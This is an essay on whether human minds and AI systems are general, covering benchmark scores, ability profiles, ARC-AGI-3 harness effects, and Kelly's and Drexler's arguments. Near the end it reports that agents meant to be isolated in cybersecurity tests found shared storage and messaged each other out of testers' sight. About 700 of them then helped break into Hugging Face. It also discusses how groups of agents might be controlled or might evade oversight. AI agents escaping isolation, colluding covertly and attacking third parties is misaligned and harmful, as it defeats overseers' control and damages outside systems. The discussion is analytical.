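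DeepMind's AlphaZero shows the difference between a general learning method and a general system. The same method produced superhuman players of chess, shogi and Go, starting with only the rules, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. AlphaZero therefore fits both Sutton's lesson about general methods and the case for specialised systems.

The contest results for o3 are also consistent with both views. As Sutton would have predicted, o3 did not need a strategy built on human ideas about how to win at the IOI. Goldfeder and colleagues would find OpenAI's protein results harder to explain, because a model that had not specialised in proteins beat some that had.

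The amount of available data may explain part of this. Methods that improve with more computing power usually need more data, and a narrow field can run out of it, while a general model can draw on text and code from every field. Where a single field has plenty of data, specialised models can also improve with scale. OpenAI found that larger versions of GPT-4b micro, trained on more protein data, improved as predictably as language models do. The bitter lesson is therefore a reason to bet against hand-built knowledge, but we can't use it to decide how many subjects one model should learn.

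### The trade-off that remains

One version of Kelly's rule is almost certainly true. Suppose a company has the best general model that can be run on a given budget, and wants the best possible system for one job. It can train a copy of the model further on that job and keep the new version only if it does the job better. The result will be at least as good as the general model at that job, though it may be worse at everything else. OpenAI did roughly this when it turned o1 into o1-ioi.

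The size of a specialist's advantage varies widely. In chess it is enormous, while in Olympiad mathematics in 2025 it was hard to find. The advantage also depends on somebody making the effort to build the specialist. Companies spend far more on general models than on most specialised ones, because they can sell a general model to almost everyone. For many jobs, either nobody will build a specialist that beats general models, or the specialist will lead only until the next general model arrives.

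Kelly's rule therefore holds for the best specialist that engineers could build, but not for the specialists that exist. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for a general system with specialised parts, and this more careful claim fits the evidence better. One AI might well handle both of their examples, designing proteins and folding laundry. A household robot has to correct its grip many times a second, so its makers would probably give it a small, fast network for moving its hands. But the large model that chooses which shirt to pick up could also design proteins.

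## How general present AI systems are

A language model can beat specialised systems in several fields and still fail at things most adults can do, so researchers disagree about whether to call it general. In the 2026 Nature article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that today's language models already have general intelligence. Several critics soon replied. Other researchers have tried to measure how broad the models' abilities are.

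### The case that AGI has arrived

Chen and colleagues start by informally defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires breadth, which means ability in many fields, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. It also requires depth, which means doing well in those fields.

According to Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, the authors think a mind can be general without being perfect or mastering every task, since experts make mistakes in their own subjects and nobody masters everything. They also think it doesn't have to work like a human brain or be superintelligent.

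Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people who chatted by text with GPT-4.5 judged it to be human 73% of the time. The middle level is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third, which few people reach.

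Chen and coauthors conclude that large language models (LLMs) are as general as people. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." In a passage quoted in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they call the view that nobody has general intelligence "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Because their article only compares models with people, it gives Kelly and LeCun no reason to change their view that human intelligence isn't general.

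### Critics of the claim

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the meaning of AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence in new situations rather than high scores on a set of tests. But the earliest known definition, Gubrud's from 1997, was about whether machines could replace people in industry and war. The critics are still right to ask whether a model that does well on a test also does well on problems unlike those on the test.

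In one medical study, models gave correct answers even when important information about the case was missing, which suggests that they had found shortcuts. Small changes to the questions made the models unreliable. In another experiment, people and models rated how trustworthy news sources were. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers.

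Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that depends on how quickly companies reorganise their work as well as on what AI can do. Part of their reply is also out of date. They described AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly fast recombinations of existing techniques, and noted that some of the problems were merely obscure. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by July 2026 the model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks that had been open for decades.

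In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and models by their outputs. Vannacci argues that we don't fully understand how human minds work, but we do know that a language model works by statistically predicting text, and this explains its behaviour without reference to intelligence. In Vannacci's view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain what it does. But no computer program could pass that test, however clever, because a program's mechanism always explains its behaviour. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't tell us how it arrives at a correct proof.

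The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better argument of this kind in the comments on Daily Nous. An enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible typed conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Good answers therefore don't prove intelligence, and it is reasonable to consider how a system produces them. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim that AGI has arrived to functionalism, a theory that explains minds by what they do. Maudlin's table is a serious problem for that theory, but it matters less to how many kinds of task a system can handle, because the table could handle every task that involves typing.

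Chen and colleagues had already answered some objections in their article. They compared models, which don't set their own goals, to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question. They answered the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who did physics while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Another commenter, Will Conner, replied that Hawking did have a body and aims of his own. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it biased to include human tasks that involve movement.

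Models also need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but the faster learner could master nine more games in the other nine years, so the answer fails if generality means the ability to learn.

Neither failures nor high scores alone settle how general a model is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who see a model fail at one kind of puzzle and conclude that it can't reason at all, since people also have such abilities to different degrees. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising scores don't show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because existing tests don't cover them all. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities,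 so the answer to Chen and colleagues' question may be yes in one sense and no in another. If so, it is more useful to look at the abilities separately.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten human abilities

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues measured how general AI systems are by adapting tests based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The tests cover ten areas, each worth 10 points. To test working memory, for example, the researchers might give a model a few nonsense words and ask for them in alphabetical order. To test long-term storage, they might ask it to recall the shopping list from an earlier conversation.

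| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

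GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics, including calculus, but zero for storing new memories, avoiding invented facts, reasoning about images, and working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Marcus was one of the authors, and the table supports his view that the models of 2025 had large gaps. It also shows how quickly some gaps closed. Developers have since replaced both models, so these scores describe earlier systems.

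"A Definition of AGI" argues that workarounds can hide a model's weaknesses. A developer can make up for a model's inability to remember by pasting an entire archive into its input, but according to the paper this is expensive and fails on work that lasts for weeks. The paper recommends publishing all ten ability scores, because a system with a total of 90 out of 100 but no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

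A total of 100 is also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents mastery of everything they test, which is more than a university degree requires, and many graduates have forgotten the calculus they learned. A model that scores 57 is therefore not necessarily 43 points behind a typical person. To test Chen and colleagues' claim directly, researchers would have to give the same tests to ordinary adults.

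### Penalising an uneven profile

An ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence should have no crippling weakness, and replaces the average with a family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n areas. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores, replaces it there. Fourati's final measure is the average of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

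Suppose two machines have an ordinary average of 50 on two abilities, but one is even and the other is not.

| Machine | Scores | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Uneven | 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 | 31.5 |

For the uneven machine, the value at p = 0 is √(90 × 10) = 30, and at p = −1 it is 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10) = 18. By the same method, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total in the table above.)

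The size of the fall depends partly on an arbitrary choice. A single score of zero would make the overall result zero whenever p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. GPT-5 then scores 16% at p = 0. If Fourati had used a thousandth instead, GPT-5 would score 31%.

The measure can also be too harsh. A blind woman with full marks in every area except visual processing, where she has none, would have an ordinary average of 90% but score only 25% at p = 0. Few people would say that she has a quarter of a general mind. How much a weakness should count depends on how much it limits everything else. Lack of long-term memory would be a severe handicap for an office assistant who has to follow a project for a year, but it hardly matters for answering a single question about chemistry.

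### The search for a common factor

Researchers have looked for a common factor in AI test scores, like the one found in human test scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the results of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation was 0.73, and one factor explained 65.6% of the variance. In people, one factor usually explains 40–60%. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, but the gains shrank as size increased.

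*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found an even stronger factor, which explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 tests. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the tests, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer collected scores on 14 tests for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though more than half the scores were missing. Nineteen models had results on all five main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component, the combination of scores that captures the most variance, explained 90% of it.

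Steady progress can produce such a factor even if the abilities are unrelated. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because older children have both. Likewise, a model from 2025 is usually better than a model from 2023 at both arithmetic and biology, because its developers worked on both. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

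Shared training data may explain some of what remains. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which contain both arithmetic and biology. A company that can afford more text and a bigger model will improve at both, whether or not the model uses the same ability for both. Developers also know which tests their customers will look at, and can work on all of them at once. As with the pocket calculators, a strong factor doesn't show how many things the models can do beyond those tests.

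Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed four of the tests in each.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The component was strongest when most developers were building larger models and training them on more data. It weakened as developers began to specialise and reasoning models such as o1 arrived. Krakauer suggests that depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge were becoming separate strengths.

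This may be right, but the last figure comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, a figure that high would occur by chance much more often. The fall from the second period to the third has better support, though those groups are small too.

Krakauer also reports that models' abilities trade off against one another once the general component is removed. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This gives Kelly little support, because the arithmetic produces such a result almost automatically. All five tests contribute nearly equally to the component, so removing it is much like measuring each result against the model's own average. These differences must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to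 be below it on others. With five tests, the expected average correlation is about −1/4 even if no ability comes at the expense of another.

### Learning unfamiliar games

These tests reveal little about how well a system learns something new, which Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to measure. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 contest scored 91.25% on the second version of the puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. But contestants build their entries for these puzzles, so a high score doesn't mean that an entry can do anything else.

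The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions, so players have to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning. General models now do well at it, but their scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it can use and what it keeps from one step to the next.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The test cost about $26,000. With a provider adapter, which is a different connection to the model, Astra scored 99.9% (EconoTimes, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter. NVIDIA (2026) reported a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30% to 100%, when the model ran inside NVIDIA's own agent system.

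Memory explains at least some of these differences. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve famous math problems but did badly at simple games. The company tripled the model's score by changing two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed old material when the record grew too long. No leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

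These two settings contain no information about any game, unlike a strategy that engineers write for one contest. A person who forgot every thought a moment after having it would also play badly, even if they reasoned well. The higher scores are therefore a fair measure of what the whole system can do, and good evidence that general models can now learn some unfamiliar tasks, at least when the task is a small game on a screen that can be learned in one sitting.

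### What remains uneven

Continual learning, in which a system keeps improving from one week to the next, is different from remembering a game until it ends. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for continual learning, and in 2026 Kelly and Oriol Vinyals both still counted it among the missing abilities. Notes can fill part of the gap, as they do for people. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to forbidding a literate person to write. But notes work best for things that someone can write down, and reading even excellent notes on swimming doesn't make a person able to swim.

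These results hardly cover physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out because they want to test the mind rather than its sensors and limbs, and Chen and colleagues also treat movement as separate from intelligence. By either standard, a machine that cannot load a dishwasher could count as fully general. Goldfeder and colleagues would not accept that, because they count walking among the things a human-level machine should do.

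The models also do some kinds of purely mental work better than others. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to check the answer, as with a proof or a computer program. Developers can train a model on millions of such tasks, rewarding it whenever a computer confirms that it succeeded. They can't do this nearly as well for a business plan or a difficult conversation with an employee, because people disagree about what a good one is and may not find out for months whether it worked.

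This gap also affects the measurements, because testers prefer questions with answers they can mark, so most tests cover the tasks models do best. All five of Krakauer's main tests have checkable answers, and it is clear whether a player has won an ARC game. A model could therefore lead on nearly every published test and still disappoint an employer. All six models in Hong's comparison failed to meet Epoch AI's standard, which fits this pattern. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had not published a result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work, which left open whether the model met OpenAI's definition of AGI.

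## What follows for AI if human minds are not fully general

Even if Kelly and LeCun are right that evolution made human minds specialised, this implies very little about AI, so they can agree about humans and still disagree about machines. Kelly concluded that AI minds will be specialised too and that superhuman AI is a myth, while LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain.

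### Kelly's argument in steps

Kelly did not lay out his argument formally, but we can write it as five statements:

1. Human minds are not general-purpose.
2. Every mind involves trade-offs, so no mind can be the best at everything.
3. No AI will be general-purpose. (This is meant to follow from 2.)
4. An AI that is not general-purpose can't outdo people at everything they do. (Kelly assumes this without stating it.)
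5. No AI will outdo people at everything they do, so superhuman AI is a myth. (This follows from 3 and 4.)

None of the steps in Kelly's argument uses the claim that human minds are not fully general. He included it partly to explain why people disagree with him. He suggests that we tend to believe thinking is exempt from engineering trade-offs because we believe our own minds are general-purpose. If we are wrong about our own minds, we lose one reason for believing this, but being wrong doesn't give us a reason to believe that trade-offs will keep machines from overtaking us.

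The argument also works only if "general-purpose" means different things in statements 3 and 4. In statement 3 it must mean "the best at everything", because that is the kind of mind trade-offs rule out. But statement 4 is then false, since a machine could be second best at everything and still outdo every person. If the term means "better than people at everything", statement 4 is true by definition, but trade-offs no longer establish statement 3.

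### Why a human limit need not be a machine limit

Kelly's own example of flight shows how machines can avoid the limits of animals. Inventors were inspired by flapping wings but ended up with propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying unknown in biology. Kelly expects engineers to invent new ways of thinking too, including some that no animal has. If he is right, the limits of human minds are a poor guide to the limits of AI.

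Whether a human limit also applies to AI depends on its cause. Griffiths traced much of the character of human intelligence to people having short lives, one brain each and no way to copy its contents. Developers can train a model on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and then run thousands of copies. Other limits, such as the impossibility of learning every possible function, apply to anything finite, including AI, and we can prove this without knowing anything about people.

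Human minds still provide some weak evidence about how general AI will be. If evolution never produced a broader mind, broad minds may be hard to make. But evolution favoured only traits that helped animals survive and reproduce, while engineers can aim for breadth directly. Tests of existing AI systems are better evidence than anything we know about brains.

### Humans as proof that general minds are possible

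The claim that human minds are not fully general weakens one common argument for AGI. The argument is that the human brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so general intelligence is physically possible and engineers may be able to build it. If the claim is true, there is no known example of a fully general mind, and the brain can't show that one is possible.

Even if human minds are not fully general, the brain proves that a mind of human breadth is possible. Most definitions of AGI require no more than that. Goldfeder and colleagues cite one from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that human-level machines should be able to do the tasks people get paid for. Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that humans are very useful without being general, so an AI could be too.

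This proof doesn't show when anyone will build such a mind, just as birds showed that flight was possible but not when people would build an aeroplane. It also doesn't show that AI can meet the broadest definitions of generality. Some of them require everything that any human can do, and no one person is a surgeon, a plumber, a composer and a tax lawyer at once.

Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argue in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* that testers have quietly moved from comparing AI with individual people to comparing it with humanity as a whole. Their example is Humanity's Last Exam, a test that nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 fields wrote for AI models. One question asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription, and another is about the tendons attached to a small bone in hummingbirds. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suspect that the median person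 would score close to zero, and they consider individual people less general than current AI models.

That is true of how many subjects a model can discuss, but not necessarily of how well it learns a new job over several months. Language models, rather than the human brain, are now the best evidence that one system can hold knowledge from a hundred fields, because they already do and no human brain ever has.

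### Better on every dimension

Kelly's first "heresy" was that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. The computer scientist Ed Felten answered him in 2017, in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Felten's example was the center fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. These are separate skills, but every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, so it is meaningful to call them better center fielders than he is.

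The same can be true under strict trade-offs. Suppose a person has 15 points divided among three abilities, and engineers have 20 to divide among the same three, so every point they add to one must come from another.

| | Language | Spatial reasoning | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Machine A | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Machine B | 12 | 7 | 1 |

Machine A scores higher than the person on all three abilities, so its average is higher however we weight them. We can therefore call it smarter without deciding which ability matters most.

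Machine B is better than the person at language and spatial reasoning but worse at planning. Which of them ranks higher overall depends on the weights, as with the two household robots, so Kelly is right that "smarter" has no single meaning in this case. But both machines have 20 points, so we can't tell from the trade-off alone which kind engineers will build.

Kelly could reply that real minds have hundreds of dimensions, which makes a machine much less likely to beat people on all of them. If a machine had a 90% chance of beating people on each of 100 independent dimensions, its chance of beating them on all 100 would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. This argument is better than the one from trade-offs, but the dimensions are not independent, because more computing power and better training tend to improve many abilities at once. Developers can also look for the remaining weaknesses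 and work on them.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Felten's post, is that we may not know the components of intelligence nearly as well as we know the skills that make a good center fielder. Without a complete list of those components, nobody can show that a machine is ahead on all of them. The objection counts equally against Kelly's prediction, because nobody can show that a machine must stay behind on one of them either.

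Felten thought that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true. It would only have to outperform us, not resemble human intelligence or be unlimited. He expected machines to overtake people gradually, on one dimension after another.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) defines "minimal AGI" and superintelligence by comparison with humans. In its economic model, each worker has two skills, coding and writing, and an ability to coordinate with others. Minimal AGI at least matches the average person working alone but does not beat the best person at every task. Superintelligence beats every human at coding, writing and coordination. Neither definition requires intelligence to be a single quantity.

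LeCun accepts Kelly's claim about people but not the last step of his argument. He told Manyika that scientists will direct AI systems the way an adviser directs PhD students, even if the systems are better than the scientists at individual problems.

An AI could also change people's lives without surpassing them at everything. For example, it could take over an accountant's work even if it were no better than the accountant at unrelated tasks such as cooking.

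### Breadth from many specialists

A collection of specialised machines might become broad even if no single machine ever does. Marvin Minsky thought the human mind worked like this, as a "society" of simple agents that feels from the inside like one self. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika see support for his idea in the cortex, which consists of similar units repeated many times. They compare its areas, such as one that specialises in reading, to human experts who have each learned a subject.

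The engineer Eric Drexler developed a similar idea for AI. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which separate systems each do a limited job, such as translating text or designing an engine part. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop in January 2019, he wrote that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

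A collection like this has to send each task to a suitable service. Drexler suggested describing tasks and services as lists of numbers, called vectors, and choosing the service whose vector points in the most similar direction. A common measure of similarity is:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Real systems use hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two, the first for language and the second for images. A request to translate a letter might be (4, 1), a translation service (5, 1) and a service that labels photographs (1, 5). The request's similarity to the translator is 21 ÷ 21.02, or almost 1, and its similarity to the photo labeller is 9 ÷ 21.02, or about 0.43, so the request goes to the translator.

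If no service is close enough, the request goes to a service that builds new ones. The collection can therefore learn to do new things even if most of its parts stop learning after training. Drexler concluded that such a collection "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence", although it need not act as a single agent.

Part of Drexler's case looks weaker now that a single language model can answer questions about organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. He saw little benefit in merging everyday work in those four fields, and he found it hard to imagine one system generalising across the whole range of human knowledge. He was closer to right in expecting developers to combine many components. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that such compound systems have become dominant, though many have a general model at the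 centre.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not general by themselves. To write a financial report, one agent could find company filings, another could extract the figures and a third could analyse them with code. A coordinating agent would then write the summary. The main reason to expect this is that the most powerful models are too expensive for most tasks, so companies often choose a cheaper one that is good enough.

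Imas and colleagues calculate how much specialists can gain by working together. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A worker's overall competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which penalises a weak skill:

competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

Each person alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. As a team, they average 5 at each skill, so their competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both skills would be more than twice as competent as either person but less competent than the pair. An AI that scored 6 at both would be more competent than the pair, even though each person would still be better than it at one skill. Specialists can therefore outdo a generalist by working together, but only if the generalist is weak enough.

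The gain also depends on coordination, and AI agents have not been good at it. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of language-model agents failed at 41–87% of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work or didn't check results properly. In September 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier to coordination between agents, and most to single agents that had become better at long tasks.

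In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in Science, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say they think the idea of AI as one gigantic mind is almost certainly wrong, and that intelligence will grow "like a city". They point out that language, writing and bureaucracy each made groups more intelligent without improving anyone's brain. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the whole system did for the economy.

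Their history is persuasive about people, but their inference from people to AI has the same gap as Kelly's. Humans had to pool their intelligence because they couldn't enlarge their brains or copy knowledge from one to another. Developers can enlarge a model and copy it, so unlike the Sumerians, they can choose whether to rely on pooling.

Evans and colleagues also report that when models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason about a hard problem, they often write something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Encouraging this made the models more accurate, which suggests that disagreement helps reasoning. But one network produced all the points of view, so the result is also evidence that a single model can get some of the benefits of a group.

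### Whether a collection is one mind

The range of work that AI can do doesn't depend on whether we count it as one mind or many. Suppose two companies each offer an AI assistant through a chat window. One runs a single large model, and the other runs 500 specialised programs and a router. If both assistants give the same answers at the same speed and price, customers have no reason to prefer either.

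There is no agreed way to count minds. We treat a brain as one mind although it has many parts, but we rarely treat a town of cooperating people as one. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of AI agents to corporations, which can act as single entities and may have aims that none of their members has. A group with a shared memory and a common goal is more plausibly one mind than a set of programs that only pass files to one another.

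Whether an AI system is a single agent or a collection of parts matters to anyone trying to control it. Drexler thinks a collection is safer. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares it to the organisations that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which nobody understood everything and no single agent was in charge. Some AI systems would propose plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose among them. Each part would have a limited task and budget. He argues that the parts would find it hard to conspire because many would have opposing roles.

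Tomašev and colleagues are more worried. Developers mostly test one system at a time, so a group of systems could become generally capable without anyone noticing. This might happen suddenly if someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks. They suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members could solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. It would also be hard to decide who was responsible for what a large group did.

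Imas and colleagues describe an incident that supports this concern. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a storage area they could all use. They turned it into a message board, exchanged 70,000 messages and developed false beliefs about how the testers would grade them. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did serious harm as a group, whether or not they formed a single mind, though Drexler could reply that nobody had given them the opposing roles he recommends.

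### As broad as a person, but different

An AI's abilities could be as broad as a person's but quite different. Suppose a person can do 60 of 100 tasks and an AI can also do 60. If the tasks are the same, the AI may be faster or cheaper, but it adds no new abilities. If only 30 are the same, the person and the AI can together do 90.

Goldfeder and colleagues see no reason to expect the most capable AI systems to be good at the same tasks as people. They would rather have AI that is strong where human judgement is poor, such as in statistics with many variables. Kelly likewise thought AI's greatest asset would be thinking differently from us. He could be right about that even if he is wrong that no AI will be general-purpose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange" intelligence, for example, could be very broad.

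AI may also differ from humans in what it wants, if it wants anything. Drexler argues that we expect intelligent beings to protect themselves because every animal we know descends from ancestors that did. Developers select models for how well they perform tasks, so a model could have a person's range of abilities without a person's drive to survive. However, he accepts that models can learn goal-directed behaviour from their training, and much of their training data was written by people who wanted to stay alive.
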